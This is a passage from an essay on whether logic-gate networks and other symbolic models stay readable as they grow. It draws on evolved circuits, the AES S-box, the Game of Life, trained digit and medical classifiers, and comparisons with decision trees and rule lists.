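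Boyar and colleagues started from a circuit of this kind and replaced the part that finds 4-bit reciprocals with one that has only 16 gates. They then gathered the XORs on either side into two blocks, each as large as possible, and minimized each block as a whole. The first block converts the input and begins computing the reciprocal. The second converts the result back and performs the final step of the S-box. Because the circuit is divided by gate type, the borders between blocks no longer match the stages of the calculation.

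Specialists can still follow the circuit. Maximov and Ekdahl could print a diagram with five labelled blocks, and equations for the middle ones, because they knew the mathematics before they saw the gates. There seems to be no experiment on how well an outsider would understand an unlabelled list of the 115 gates. Knowing the rule also doesn't determine which circuit to use, and engineers are still redesigning this one. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) reduced its depth to 12 in *Bitsliced Segment-Based Search Technique for Low-Depth and Hardware-Efficient S-Box Circuits*.

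Cryptographers studying obfuscation have shown that, under standard assumptions, a program can rewrite a circuit so that every gate is still visible but no practical analysis can tell which of two equivalent circuits of the same size the rewritten circuit came from.

### Circuits that nobody designed

The S-box circuit began with modules that optimization partly merged. In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues studied circuits that no one designed. Their program makes some random circuits, keeps the one whose truth table is closest to the target, fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of it, and repeats this many times.

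One of its tasks was to multiply two 3-bit numbers. The usual 30-gate circuit follows long multiplication, using AND gates to multiply pairs of digits and adders to sum the rows. Out of 550 runs of around three million generations each, 178 produced a correct circuit, and 29 of these circuits had fewer than 30 gates. The smallest had 27, one of which was redundant. The researchers examined the remaining 26 gates but could not tell whether the circuit contained any repeating modules.

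Part of the evolved circuit looks wrong to anyone who expects long multiplication. The lowest digit of the answer is the product of the two lowest input digits, A₁ and B₁. The usual circuit only outputs this digit, but the evolved circuit also uses it to compute the third and fourth digits.

This probably works for a simple reason. In long multiplication, the second column contains A₂B₁ and A₁B₂, and it produces a carry when both are 1. That happens only when all four digits are 1, which is also when A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ are both 1. The circuit can therefore get the carry from A₁B₁, which it has already computed for the lowest digit. A person can work this out for one part of a small circuit, but it takes separate algebra, and the same explanation may not help with the next part.

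Later searches saved more gates. *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits* (Miller, Job and Vassilev, 2000) reported 3-bit multipliers with 20% fewer gates than the best conventional design. In *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge from the Conventional*, Vassilev and Miller reached 23 gates by starting from the conventional circuit instead of a random one. In *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits* (2000), Vassilev, Job and Miller evolved a 4-bit multiplier with 57 gates, about 11% fewer than usual.

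| Task | Gates with the usual modules | Gates after a search for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit numbers | 37 | 37 |
| Count the ones among 5 bits | 12 | 11 |
| Count the ones among 16 bits | 63 | 59 |
| Multiply two 3-bit numbers | 30 | 23 |
| Multiply two 4-bit numbers | 64 | 57 |

For these tasks, then, keeping the modules takes at most about 30% more gates. That seems a small increase for a circuit people can understand, though it might be larger if someone finds smaller circuits. For long counts, Kulikov and colleagues report that the best known circuits take about 4.5 gates per input bit, while the best proof shows only that at least 2.5 are necessary.

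Modules also let engineers extend a design. Someone who understands the conventional 3-bit multiplier can build a 64-bit one, but the evolved multipliers provide no method for building larger ones. Vassilev and Miller regretted that nobody had yet inferred modules from them that would keep their savings. They also evolved circuits from small ready-made modules instead of single gates (*Scalability Problems of Digital Circuit Evolution*, 2000). This made the search faster, but larger modules produced larger circuits.

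Evolution sometimes produces circuits that people can read. Miller and colleagues also evolved adders, allowing multiplexers, which pass on one of two inputs depending on a third. Their best one-bit adder has three gates, two XORs and a multiplexer. Their best two-bit adder is two copies of it, with the carry from one feeding the other. The researchers could read off the principle for adders of any size, though they admit engineers already knew it. A plausible explanation is that splitting an adder into columns wastes no gates, so undoing the split wouldn't help a search find a smaller circuit.

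The usual training method for logic-gate networks doesn't reward small circuits, so nothing forces it to merge modules. The more likely problem is that modules never form. If some do, synthesis software may break them up afterwards when it looks for gates to share. A pruned circuit might then be easier to read than the smaller circuit the software makes from it, which is another reason not to treat the lowest gate count as a measure of readability.

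### What the labels do

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth uses a small causal diagram to argue that labels make logical models look readable. In the diagram, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

Wentworth then replaces each label with a random string. The arrows and the mathematics stay the same, but the diagram no longer seems to explain anything. The same model could equally be about sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both affecting how well someone sleeps, and sleep affecting how much they get done the next day.

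Wentworth argues that interpretability consists of connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, so it is fair to criticize a model for losing its labels even if it was never supposed to work them out for itself. Researchers who find a part of a neural network that reliably responds to trees have found such a connection. If a logical model has a part labelled "tree", someone still has to check that the part really does track trees. The label can even make matters worse by persuading people that they already know it does.

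The reply about 5 and 5,000 unlabelled parameters shows that readability depends on more than labels. Someone given the five-gate adder with no labels on its wires can still write out all eight rows of its truth table and notice that the two outputs give the number of ones among the inputs, in binary. With 5,000 unlabelled gates and no repetition, this would be hopeless.

But 5,000 gates could also be 1,000 copies of the one-bit adder. A reader who noticed the repetition would have only one kind of part to understand, and could work out what the circuit does even without labels. The number of distinct kinds of part seems a better guide to difficulty than the total number of gates, at least when the parts are connected in a simple pattern.

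On the other hand, someone who learns that the 115-gate circuit is the AES S-box can look up the rule and predict every output without examining a single gate. Similarly, anyone who knows that the evolved circuit multiplies, and which wires carry which digits, can predict its answers without knowing how it gets them. Modules help to explain how a circuit works, which naming the whole circuit does not do.

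Another comment under Wentworth's post lists large symbolic models that are useful and fairly interpretable, though too complex for one person to understand. They include the Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software RenderMan, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These are good evidence that size alone doesn't rule out understanding, but people wrote these programs, divided them into modules and named the parts as they went. A further reply raises the worry that a model learned from data might lose this kind of structure if it had to cover the whole world instead of a small, tidy subject.

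### Names in a trained logic-gate network

A network trained on tables of data starts with some named inputs. If the clinic trained one on patient records, the column headings would show that one input means "over 50" and another means "smokes". A gate in the first layer might then mean "over 50 and smokes", which is still a natural description of a patient.

Names become less helpful deeper in the network. A gate in the second layer might mean "over 50 and smokes, or has exactly one of high blood pressure and diabetes". This name is accurate, but it only restates the formula in words. To shorten it, the reader needs a concept that matches the formula, and for many wires there may not be one.

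Exact gates give the reader an advantage that is missing from Wentworth's argument. If someone suggests that a wire means "has at least two of these four risk factors", a reader can check all 16 combinations and be certain whether that is right. "At high risk of a stroke" is harder to check because it isn't defined in terms of the inputs. A truth table can't settle it, so the reader would need data on which patients went on to have strokes. The label might be right for most patients and wrong for an unusual group. In this respect, a logic-gate network is much like Wentworth's part labelled "tree".

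When the inputs are pictures, even the input names do little to make a network readable. Each input bit counts as a named signal, but people don't recognize a seven from the brightness of single spots. They would describe it as a horizontal stroke with a slanting one below it. Writing the seven slightly further to the left would change many of the bits, even though the same description would still fit.

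Random wiring makes it harder to recognise a pen stroke in what the gates compute. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and if a gate reads two pixels at random, the chance that they are neighbours, counting diagonals, is about 1%. In a first layer of 8,000 gates, only about 80 would compare neighbouring pixels. Most of the others would combine pixels with no obvious connection, such as one near the top left and one near the bottom right. Even a reader who named every input correctly could only describe the output of such a gate as something like "bright here and dark there".

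Designers can supply some of the missing structure before training begins. The convolutional networks that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2024 apply the same small trees of gates at many positions in the picture, much as the learned Game of Life circuit applies one set of gates to every cell of a grid. A reader who understood one tree would understand all its copies, and so would have far fewer gates to study than the network contains. However, training still chooses the gates inside each tree, and the trees' outputs still have no names.

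## How many gates trained networks use, and which have been read

Premise 5 was that useful networks have more gates than a person's limit allows. This is true of every accurate picture-recognition network published so far, but not of some networks that sort patients by their test results. The table compares sizes across tasks and includes figures from two papers on the same network design. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, Yue and Jha (2024) trained small networks on medical and other records, and Suh and Jha later distilled neural networks into that design. Both papers count "high-level operations", so comparing a blood test result with a cutoff is one operation even though it takes many gates.

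| Task | Size | What it counts | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard pattern | 22 | Active gates | Draws the pattern | Miotti and colleagues |
| Checkerboard pattern | 5 | Gates left after pruning | Draws the pattern | Miotti and colleagues |
| Game of Life | 336 | Active gates | All 512 cases right | Miotti and colleagues |
| Coloured stripes | 465 | Active gates | Draws the pattern | Miotti and colleagues |
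| Lizard outline | 577 | Active gates | Draws the pattern | Miotti and colleagues |
| MONK-1 | 144 | All gates | 100% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| MONK-2 | 72 | All gates | 90.9% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| MONK-3 | 72 | All gates | 97.7% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| Income (Adult census data) | 1,280 | All gates | 84.8% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| Diabetes | 9 | High-level operations | 85.8%, balanced | Suh and Jha |
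| Heart failure | 48 | High-level operations, average | 68.4%, balanced | Yue and Jha |
| Chronic kidney disease | 73 | High-level operations | 100%, balanced | Suh and Jha |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2,000 | All gates | 97.25% | *LILogic Net* |
| Handwritten digits | 8,000 | All gates | 98.45% | *LILogic Net* |
| Handwritten digits | 32,000 | All gates | 98.95% | *LILogic Net* |
| Handwritten digits | 48,000 | All gates | 97.69% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
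| Handwritten digits | 384,000 | All gates | 98.47% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| Handwritten digits | 147,000 | After rewriting, probably with the vote counter | 98.46% | Petersen and colleagues (2024) |
| Handwritten digits | 1.27 million | After rewriting, probably with the vote counter | 99.35% | Petersen and colleagues (2024) |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 256,000 | All gates | 60.98% | *LILogic Net* |
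| Small colour photographs | 5.12 million | All gates | 62.14% | Petersen and colleagues (2022) |
| Small colour photographs | 61 million | After rewriting | 86.29% | Petersen and colleagues (2024) |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50% when there are two classes, even if one is rare.

### Circuits that draw patterns

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Miotti and colleagues trained logic-gate networks to act as this rule, so every cell runs a copy of the same circuit.

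In the checkerboard experiment, a 16 × 16 grid started in a random state and ran for 20 steps, and only the final grid was compared with the target. The network had about 3,000 gates available, but after training only 22 were active and five affected the output. Five two-input gates have at most ten inputs between them, so a reader could list every input combination, at most 1,024, and could read the whole circuit in an hour.

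The circuit only describes what one cell does in one step, though. Working out by hand what the whole grid does would take 5 gates × 256 cells × 20 steps = 25,600 gate evaluations. When the researchers ran the grid, they saw the pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured that direction. The same gates also produced a checkerboard on a grid four times as wide and high, and repaired it after the researchers switched a block of cells off and on again. Someone who had read the five gates might be able to predict this behaviour with further work.

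The Game of Life is a cellular automaton with a short rule. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A cell and its neighbours have only 512 possible combinations of states, so Miotti and colleagues could train on all of them. The resulting circuit gets every case right, so it computes the rule exactly.

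It does so with 336 active gates. By the formula for description length, listing them takes about 6,000 bits, whereas a table of the rule's 512 outputs takes 512. Someone who knows the rule can also build a much smaller circuit by hand:

1. Two one-bit adders and a half adder add up the neighbours in groups of three, three and two. This takes 12 gates.
2. A third one-bit adder adds the three sum digits, which takes five more gates. Its own sum digit is 1 when the number of live neighbours is odd.
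3. There are now four carries, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, each worth two neighbours. If exactly one of them is 1, the cell has two or three live neighbours. Seven gates can check this: ((p XOR q) XOR (r XOR s)) AND ((p OR q) XOR (r OR s)).
4. The cell is alive at the next step if this check succeeds and either the number of neighbours is odd or the cell is already alive. This takes an AND and an OR.

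The total is 26 gates. A search might save a gate or two, as it did for the five-bit counter, but no circuit can have fewer than eight, because combining nine inputs into one output takes at least eight two-input gates.

The trained circuit therefore has about 13 times as many gates as the handmade one. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Miotti and colleagues count constants and NOTs as active and pruned only the checkerboard circuit. (The total of 3,199 gates from which the 336 come is also uncertain, since the layer sizes they list add up to 2,415.)

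Premise 4 is clearly false for this circuit, because a one-sentence description predicts every output. But that description came from the mathematician John Conway, who invented the game in 1970, so nobody had to extract it from the gates. Miotti and colleagues print a diagram of the circuit without explaining how it counts neighbours. The circuit would make a good test of reading, since the experimenter knows the right answer and could check whether people who had never heard of the game find it.

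The other two patterns are harder. The lizard is an outline on a 20 × 20 grid, which the circuit grows from a single cell in 12 steps. Each cell stores 128 bits, but training compares only one of them with the picture, so the other 127 can carry any signals that help. The coloured stripes take 30 steps and use 64 bits per cell, three of which set the colour. A reader of either circuit would have to interpret dozens of unnamed signals.

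Miotti and colleagues trained circuits that used 22 active gates for a checkerboard, 465 for diagonal stripes and 577 for a lizard. The researchers suggest that circuit size naturally adjusts to the complexity of the pattern. If that were generally true, a large circuit would indicate a complicated task. But three patterns are not much evidence, especially as the larger circuits also had more bits per cell and more gates to choose from. The stripes are a regular pattern, like the checkerboard, yet they took about four-fifths as many gates as the lizard. The Game of Life has a simpler rule than a drawing of a lizard, but its circuit still has 336 gates.

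### The networks of 2022 and 2024

The smallest networks that Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022 were for the MONK problems, three tests from 1991 about imaginary robots with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour. The correct rules are public, so anyone can compare a network with the rule it was supposed to learn.

In MONK-2, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first listed value. A circuit of 17 gates can check this, using two one-bit adders, a half adder and five other gates. The trained logic-gate networks had 72 gates and averaged 90.9% accuracy. An ordinary neural network with 162 parameters got every case right, so the task was learnable.

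The 72-gate networks are small enough that someone might manage to read one. The obvious summary, "exactly two attributes", would be wrong about the network in roughly one case in eleven. An exact description would have to include the network's mistakes, which may not follow any simple pattern, so even a very small trained circuit may lack a short faithful description.

The next size up was a network of 1,280 gates that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was 84.8% accurate, and logistic regression, a weighted sum with 234 parameters, did equally well. Someone who wanted a readable model for this task would do better to start with logistic regression.

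Networks that classify images used far more gates, and adding gates brought smaller and smaller gains. On handwritten digits, increasing the number of gates from 48,000 to 384,000 reduced the error rate from 2.3% to 1.5%. On small colour photographs, increasing it from 1.28 million to 5.12 million raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.1%.

The convolutional networks of 2024 did much better on photographs. Petersen and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy with 3.08 million gates, 80.2% with 16 million and 86.3% with 61 million. These totals include every copy of each repeated tree of gates. In the smallest digit network, the first stage has 16 different trees and each later stage has three times as many as the one before. With three stages and seven gates per tree, it has 208 different trees, or 1,456 gates, excluding the randomly wired layers at the end. The published size of this network is 147,000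 gates.

### What learned wiring changed

The 2022 networks connected their gates at random, and many of the gates probably made up for unhelpful connections. *LILogic Net* trains the connections too. Each gate input starts as a weighted mixture of many candidate wires, and training gradually settles on one wire, much as it settles on one of the sixteen gate types.

With a single layer of 8,000 gates, random wiring gave 91.5% accuracy on handwritten digits and learned wiring gave 98.45%. (The introduction to *LILogic Net* gives 98.95% for this network, but the results give that figure for a network of 32,000 gates.) *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* describes a similar method and also reports 98.45% with 8,000 gates. The 2022 design needed 384,000 gates to do equally well, so learned wiring reduced the count by a factor of nearly 50. The training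 data may explain part of this reduction, since *LILogic Net* used ten altered copies of every picture, but the randomly wired network had those too and did much worse.

Small networks with learned wiring also perform best in a shape that is easier to read, a single layer. With 8,000 gates, the best accuracy was 98.45% in one layer, 98.28% in two layers of 4,000 and 97.71% in four layers of 2,000. In a single layer, every gate reads two pixels, so no gate depends on an unnamed intermediate signal.

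The gains on photographs were smaller. *LILogic Net* needed 256,000 gates to match the accuracy of a randomly wired network with 1.28 million. Both were far less accurate than the largest convolutional network, which reached 86.3%.

Convolutional networks can also grow without learning much that is new. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of trees within each layer by counting the truth-table rows on which gates in corresponding positions differed. In a network with 128 trees in its first layer, two trees differed on 3.05 rows on average. With 512 trees, the average fell to 1.86 and accuracy stopped improving.

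This would give a reader fewer kinds of tree to learn, but the reader would still have to find out what each tree detects. The measure doesn't include where a tree's inputs come from, and two trees with identical gates can respond to different parts of a picture.

Park and colleagues address this problem by dividing the trees into groups and letting a small circuit choose one group for each picture. In one comparison with the same total number of trees, this raised accuracy on photographs from 68.6% to 70.3%. Someone tracing a single picture can also skip the groups that the circuit did not choose, a shortcut that logic-gate networks usually lack. Understanding how the network treats pictures in general still requires studying all the groups and the circuit that chooses between them.

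Gate counts rise again in tasks with many classes. Brändle and colleagues created an artificial task with up to 2,000 classes, in which each class fixes between 5 and 40 of the 784 input bits and leaves the rest random. Nineteen AND-type gates are enough to recognize a class with 20 fixed bits. The trained networks had hundreds of thousands of gates, or over a million in the larger version, which still beat the ordinary neural network used for comparison at 2,000 classes. As with the Game of Life, the size of the trained circuit does not indicate that a short description exists.

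Real photographs were harder. With 256,000 gates per layer, the networks came close to the ordinary neural network on up to about 100 classes but fell behind on more. Doubling the layer size made no significant difference. Brändle and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a final gate in a six-layer network depends on at most 64 of the 9,216 input bits. Adding layers would let each final gate use more of the picture but would also make its rule harder to read.

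### Could a person read the smallest digit network?

The smallest network in the *LILogic Net* experiments has 2,000 gates in one layer and classifies 97.25% of digits correctly. At five seconds per gate, a person could trace one picture through it in a little under three hours, plus the time to count the votes. Listing the gates takes about 46,000 bits, which a person could read in 77 minutes at 10 bits per second, compared with 16 days for the larger network from 2022.

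The network is also simpler than 2,000 gates might suggest. Each digit has 200 gates, and each gate tests two pixels. The formulas that training uses for the gates, such as *a* + *b* − 2*ab* for XOR, are exact when the inputs are bits, so adding up all 200 gives an exact formula for the digit's total:

$$\text{votes} = c + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} v_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

Here each *x* is a pixel, 1 if bright and 0 if dark. The numbers *c*, *w* and *v* are whole numbers, and at most 200 of the *v*'s are not zero. The network consists of ten such totals. Each could be drawn as a picture, with pixels shaded by their weights and lines joining the pairs whose *v* is not zero.

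The pairs seem to matter a great deal, since a weighted sum of single pixels got only 91.6% of digits right in the 2022 experiments. A reader would have to take in up to 200 pairs for each digit, far more than the strict maximum of 32 concepts recommended in the research on photo explanations. The pictures might reveal something simpler, such as a group of pairs that together detect the gap at the top of a four, but *LILogic Net* includes no attempt to find such patterns.

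Testing whether someone had read this network would also be awkward, because a person who knows nothing about the gates can predict its output about 97% of the time by looking at the digit. The test would have to use pictures the network gets wrong, or patterns that are not digits.

The smallest accurate digit network, with 2,000 gates, is almost small enough for a person to trace but probably still too big to read. The experiments did not include smaller networks, so they don't show how accurate one with 200 gates would be. The vote counter takes nearly another 10,000 gates but would add little to the difficulty.

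### Networks meant for doctors

Brudermueller and colleagues, who argued for small logical networks in patient care, published *Making Logic Learnable with Neural Networks* in 2020. According to Petersen and colleagues, Brudermueller's group trained a neural network, converted it into random forests (collections of decision trees) and then into AND and NOT gates. The group tried this on data about gastrointestinal bleeding and on a long-running study of US veterans. Suh and Jha add that the conversion loses some accuracy.

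If a hospital kept the neural network and used the circuit only to explain it, the explanation would be wrong wherever their outputs differed. Neither Petersen and colleagues nor Suh and Jha mention any test of whether doctors could read the circuits.

Yue and Jha train logic gates directly on records instead of converting a neural network. Their networks compare measurements with cutoffs, combine the results in layers of gates, then add up votes for each class. Training chooses the cutoffs, gates and connections. Some cutoffs move outside the range of the data, so their comparisons always give the same answer and can be removed. Algebra software then simplifies what is left.

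They trained these networks on 20 datasets and printed diagrams of three of the networks. One predicts the outcome for patients with cirrhosis, using 10 of the 15 facts about each patient, and has a balanced accuracy of 59.3%, where guessing would score 33%. The other two are for heart failure (6 of 11 facts, 70.5%) and liver disease (5 of 10 facts, 72.5%). All three were more accurate than the method's average for the same disease.

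The size of a trained network depends heavily on how its operations are counted. Yue and Jha's heart failure networks averaged 48 high-level operations, or about 2,400 when counted as single gates. Most of the difference comes from the cutoffs. In their conversion, comparing two 16-bit numbers appears to take 183 gates, whereas a doctor reads "creatinine above the cutoff" as a single named signal. The high-level count is a much better guide to how hard the diagram is to read, and it is well below the 100 operations at which Slack and colleagues suggested people may begin to struggle.

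Yue and Jha call their networks interpretable by nature and explain how to follow the symbols in a diagram. They do not report showing the diagrams to doctors or asking anyone to predict a network's output.

Suh and Jha traced one patient through a diagram of their network, which detects hepatitis C from four of the 12 available measurements with a balanced accuracy of 93.6%. The network probably has 22 high-level operations, because an entry of that size in their results has the same accuracy. For this patient, "disease" got eight votes and "healthy" got seven. They traced the eight votes back to the measurements and explained the decision by a high level of the enzyme ALP and low levels of two others, AST and GGT.

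This explanation leaves out the seven votes on the other side. Because the margin is one vote, a small change in the fourth measurement might reverse the result even if the three enzymes stayed the same. Suh and Jha don't show that the three conditions are a sufficient reason, meaning that every patient who met them would get the same answer. With only four measurements and a handful of cutoffs, someone could check this by going through all the combinations.

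The explanation is also medically odd, because doctors usually treat high levels of AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, but this network counted low levels as evidence of disease. It may have picked up a quirk of the data, or the low levels may make sense only in combination with the high ALP. A doctor could notice the problem from the diagram and ask about it, which would be almost impossible with 384,000 gates. This is probably the best example so far of what a readable logic-gate network could offer, although only the people who made it are known to have read it.

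Some of Suh and Jha's other networks are even smaller. One detects diabetes with nine high-level operations and a balanced accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 94.9% for the neural network it learned from. Another detects chronic kidney disease with 73 operations and classified every test patient correctly. The kidney data are easy to classify, since several standard methods also score 99% or more, but a perfect score on an easy medical task is still useful. Premise 5 is false for tasks like these.

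On some other datasets, the small networks did badly. For pancreatic cancer, none of Suh and Jha's logic networks scored above 57%, where guessing scores 50% and the neural network scored 83.7%. For recognizing printed letters from 16 measurements of their shape, the best logic network scored 75.5% and the neural network 97%. Too few gates may not be the main reason, since one pancreatic cancer network with 3,043 high-level operations scored 56.4%, while another with 28 scored 55.6%.

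## Decision trees, rule lists and other symbolic models as they grow

A hospital that wanted a readable model for diabetes or kidney disease could use a decision tree, a list of rules or a points score instead of a logic-gate network. Researchers have recommended all three as readable for decades. If these models also become hard to read as they grow, size is a general problem rather than one specific to logic gates.

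### The clinic's rule in five forms

The clinic's referral rule, "at least two out of three", takes four gates as a circuit. A decision tree for it has five questions:

- Is the patient over 50?
  - Yes. Does the patient smoke?
    - Yes: refer.
    - No. High blood pressure? If yes, refer. If no, do not refer.
  - No. Does the patient smoke?
    - Yes. High blood pressure? If yes, refer. If no, do not refer.
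    - No: do not refer.

No patient needs more than three of the five questions. A rule list works from the top down, and the first rule that applies decides the case:

1. If the patient is over 50 and smokes, refer.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is not over 50 and does not smoke, do not refer.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has high blood pressure, refer.
4. Otherwise, do not refer.

Rule 3, read on its own, seems to send everyone with high blood pressure to a specialist. It is correct only because rule 2 has already covered patients who have neither of the other risk factors.

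The rules in a rule set have no order. For the clinic, the rule set is the flat rule again, with one AND-rule for each pair of risk factors. A scoring model adds up points and compares the total with a cutoff. For the clinic, each risk factor would be worth one point and the cutoff would be two.

The score is the easiest of the five to read because it is almost the same as the English sentence. The tree is probably the easiest to apply to a single patient. Only the rule set and the score have fewer units than the circuit, but one of the circuit's signals, x, has no natural name.

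| Model | Unit | What a person combines to predict one case | What a person combines to grasp the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A question about one input | The answers along one branch | All the branches |
| Rule list | An if-then rule | The rules down to the first that applies | Every rule, with the exceptions that earlier rules create |
| Rule set | An AND-rule | One rule that applies, or all of them to be sure that none does | All the rules and their overlaps |
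| Scoring model | The points for one input | The points for every input | The points, the cutoff and the combinations that reach it |
| Logic-gate network | A gate | Nearly all the gates | What the gates do together |

Now suppose the clinic had 20 risk factors and referred patients with at least 10 of them.

| Model | At least 2 of 3 | At least 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 3 weights and a cutoff | 20 weights and a cutoff |
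| Gate circuit | 4 gates | 84 gates |
| Rule set | 3 rules | 184,756 rules |
| Decision tree | 5 questions | 352,715 questions |

The larger circuit counts the risk factors with adders, which take 81 gates, and uses three more gates to check whether the total is at least 10. A better design might need fewer gates, but the rule set can't be made smaller because every group of ten risk factors needs its own rule.

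The tree can't be smaller either. Whichever risk factor comes first, a "yes" leaves the problem of finding at least 9 among the other 19, and a "no" leaves the problem of finding at least 10 among them. If *L*(*n*, *k*) is the number of final branches in a tree for "at least *k* of *n*", then

$$L(n,k) = L(n-1,\,k-1) + L(n-1,\,k) = \binom{n+1}{k}$$

For 10 of 20, this gives 352,716 final branches. A tree with yes-or-no questions always has one fewer question than final branches, so this one has 352,715 questions. A nurse could still use it for one patient by answering at most 20 questions, but nobody could read all of it.

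Other rules suit a tree better. Suppose the clinic referred people over 50 if they smoked, and everyone else if they had high blood pressure. A tree for this rule has three questions, but no scoring model can express it. The clinic would refer an older smoker with normal blood pressure and a younger non-smoker with high blood pressure. It would not refer an older non-smoker with high blood pressure or a younger smoker with normal blood pressure. Each pair includes one older person, one smoker and one person with high blood pressure, so the two pairs have the same combined score. But both people in the first pair would have to reach the cutoff and both in the second would have to fall short of it, so the first pair's combined score would have to be higher.

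A type of model that needs only a few parts to express one rule can need an enormous number to express another, or be unable to express it at all. The designer has to choose the type before knowing the rule.

### Hidden exceptions and useless conditions

Each rule in a list depends on all the rules above it, so a list of 10 rules has 45 pairs that could affect each other, and a list of 100 has 4,950. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) uses flight delays to illustrate the problem. One rule predicts a 72% chance of delay for flights in winter snow, and another predicts a 35% chance for evening departures from large airports. A flight that leaves a large airport at 18:30 on 20 December in falling snow fits both rules.

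If the snow rule comes first in a list, the second rule means "evening departures from large airports, except in winter snow", but a reader sees only the part before "except". Rule sets are supposed to avoid this, but Yang and van Leeuwen argue that most don't, because when two rules give different predictions for a flight, the software picks one by a ranking that the printed rules don't show, such as which was more accurate on past data. Their own method instead bases the prediction on all past flights that met either rule's condition. Each rule can then be read on its own, though a reader who wants the exact probability for a flight still has to find every rule that covers it.

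The branches of a decision tree never overlap, so they can't give conflicting answers. However, keeping them separate can require conditions that don't affect the answer. One branch of the clinic's tree refers patients who are 50 or younger, smoke and have high blood pressure. Smoking and high blood pressure are enough for a referral at any age, but a doctor reading this branch might think that being younger is a reason to refer. Four of the tree's six branches contain one unnecessary condition like this.

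In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that there is no limit to how many irrelevant conditions a branch can contain. Take the rule "refer anyone with at least one of these ten risk factors". Whichever factor the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the case and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine factors. The tree therefore has a branch with nine noes followed by a yes. That yes is a sufficient reason for the referral, so the other nine conditions on the branch are irrelevant. This happens whatever order the tree tests the factors in.

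The same thing happens in practice, even in trees from software designed to find the smallest accurate tree. In published examples of such trees, Izza and colleagues found useless conditions on 55% to 75% of the branches. One tree with seven questions judges whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. On one of its branches, X is in the top right and bottom right corners but not in the centre or the other two corners. The two corners that X does occupy are enough to fix the tree's answer. (They are not enough to win the game, so the tree is only approximately right about tic-tac-toe.)

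A computer can remove the useless conditions from a branch quickly. It drops each condition in turn and checks whether a case that meets the remaining ones could reach a different answer. If so, it puts the condition back. This shortens the explanation of each decision, which is useful to a doctor with one patient, but someone who wants to understand the whole tree still has to read every branch.

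### Why some logical networks have only two layers

Rule sets are the shallowest of these models that can express every rule. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) chose this form in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*. Their networks first process each input separately, for example by comparing a weight with a cutoff. The results pass through a layer of AND units, which can take many inputs and negate any of them, and then a layer of OR units.

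They give two reasons for not adding more layers. Deeper networks of this kind are harder to train. They are also harder to read, because each added layer makes a unit's connection to the named inputs more indirect and complicated.

This avoids nameless intermediate signals like the clinic's x, but it may need far too many rules. The experiments used 128 rules per network, which is just enough for the parity of eight bits and far too few for 20. Two layers work very well, though, when the task's rule is flat. Trained on final tic-tac-toe boards, the network learned exactly when X has won. The board has eight lines of three squares, so one AND-rule per line is enough.

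Perreault and colleagues compared this with an earlier design that also has AND and OR units but adds up weighted votes at the end. On the same boards, what that network learned about the game was spread across many units, and no single unit represented a winning line. Logic-gate networks also end in a vote, and this result suggests that the vote itself makes them harder to read. When many units can each contribute a little, training does not push any one of them to learn a complete rule.

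### How much accuracy a small model costs

Yue and Jha compared logic networks with decision trees and six other methods on 20 datasets, so their results give some idea of what a reader loses by insisting on a small model. The trees averaged between 5 and 101 parameters, depending on the dataset, and the logic networks between 98 and about 1,300. A parameter here is a stored number, such as a cutoff or a reference to an input, so these are not gate counts. The tree figures fit a formula of five parameters per question, plus one, so the trees had between about one and 20 questions.

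The trees had the worst average rank for accuracy of the eight methods, 6.1, and the logic networks had the best, 2.3. The logic networks beat the trees on all 20 datasets, but by less than four percentage points on 13 of them. The average balanced accuracy was 71.9% for the trees and 77.9% for the logic networks, and a few datasets account for much of that difference.

| Task | Tree: parameters | Tree: balanced accuracy | Logic network: parameters | Logic network: balanced accuracy |
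|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 21 | 90.7% | 127 | 91.1% |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS data) | 8 | 63.7% | 136 | 67.6% |
| Heart disease | 19 | 71.8% | 209 | 81.5% |
| Activity, from phone sensors | 39 | 70.3% | 1,100 | 87.1% |
| Printed letters | 101 | 39.7% | 1,300 | 69.1% |

A tree with 20 questions loses almost no accuracy for hepatitis C but is useless for printed letters. It has 21 final branches, so it can predict at most 21 of the 26 letters. Even if it classified all of those correctly, its balanced accuracy would be at most 81%.

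Larger trees can do much better, so the low scores don't show that trees are inaccurate in general. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) compared seven rule-based methods on ten datasets. A decision tree limited to ten levels, which can have up to 1,024 final branches, had the highest average accuracy, at 83.6%. They also describe a collection of hundreds of rules as "essentially a black box". This is their opinion rather than an experimental result, but it would apply to many trees of this size.

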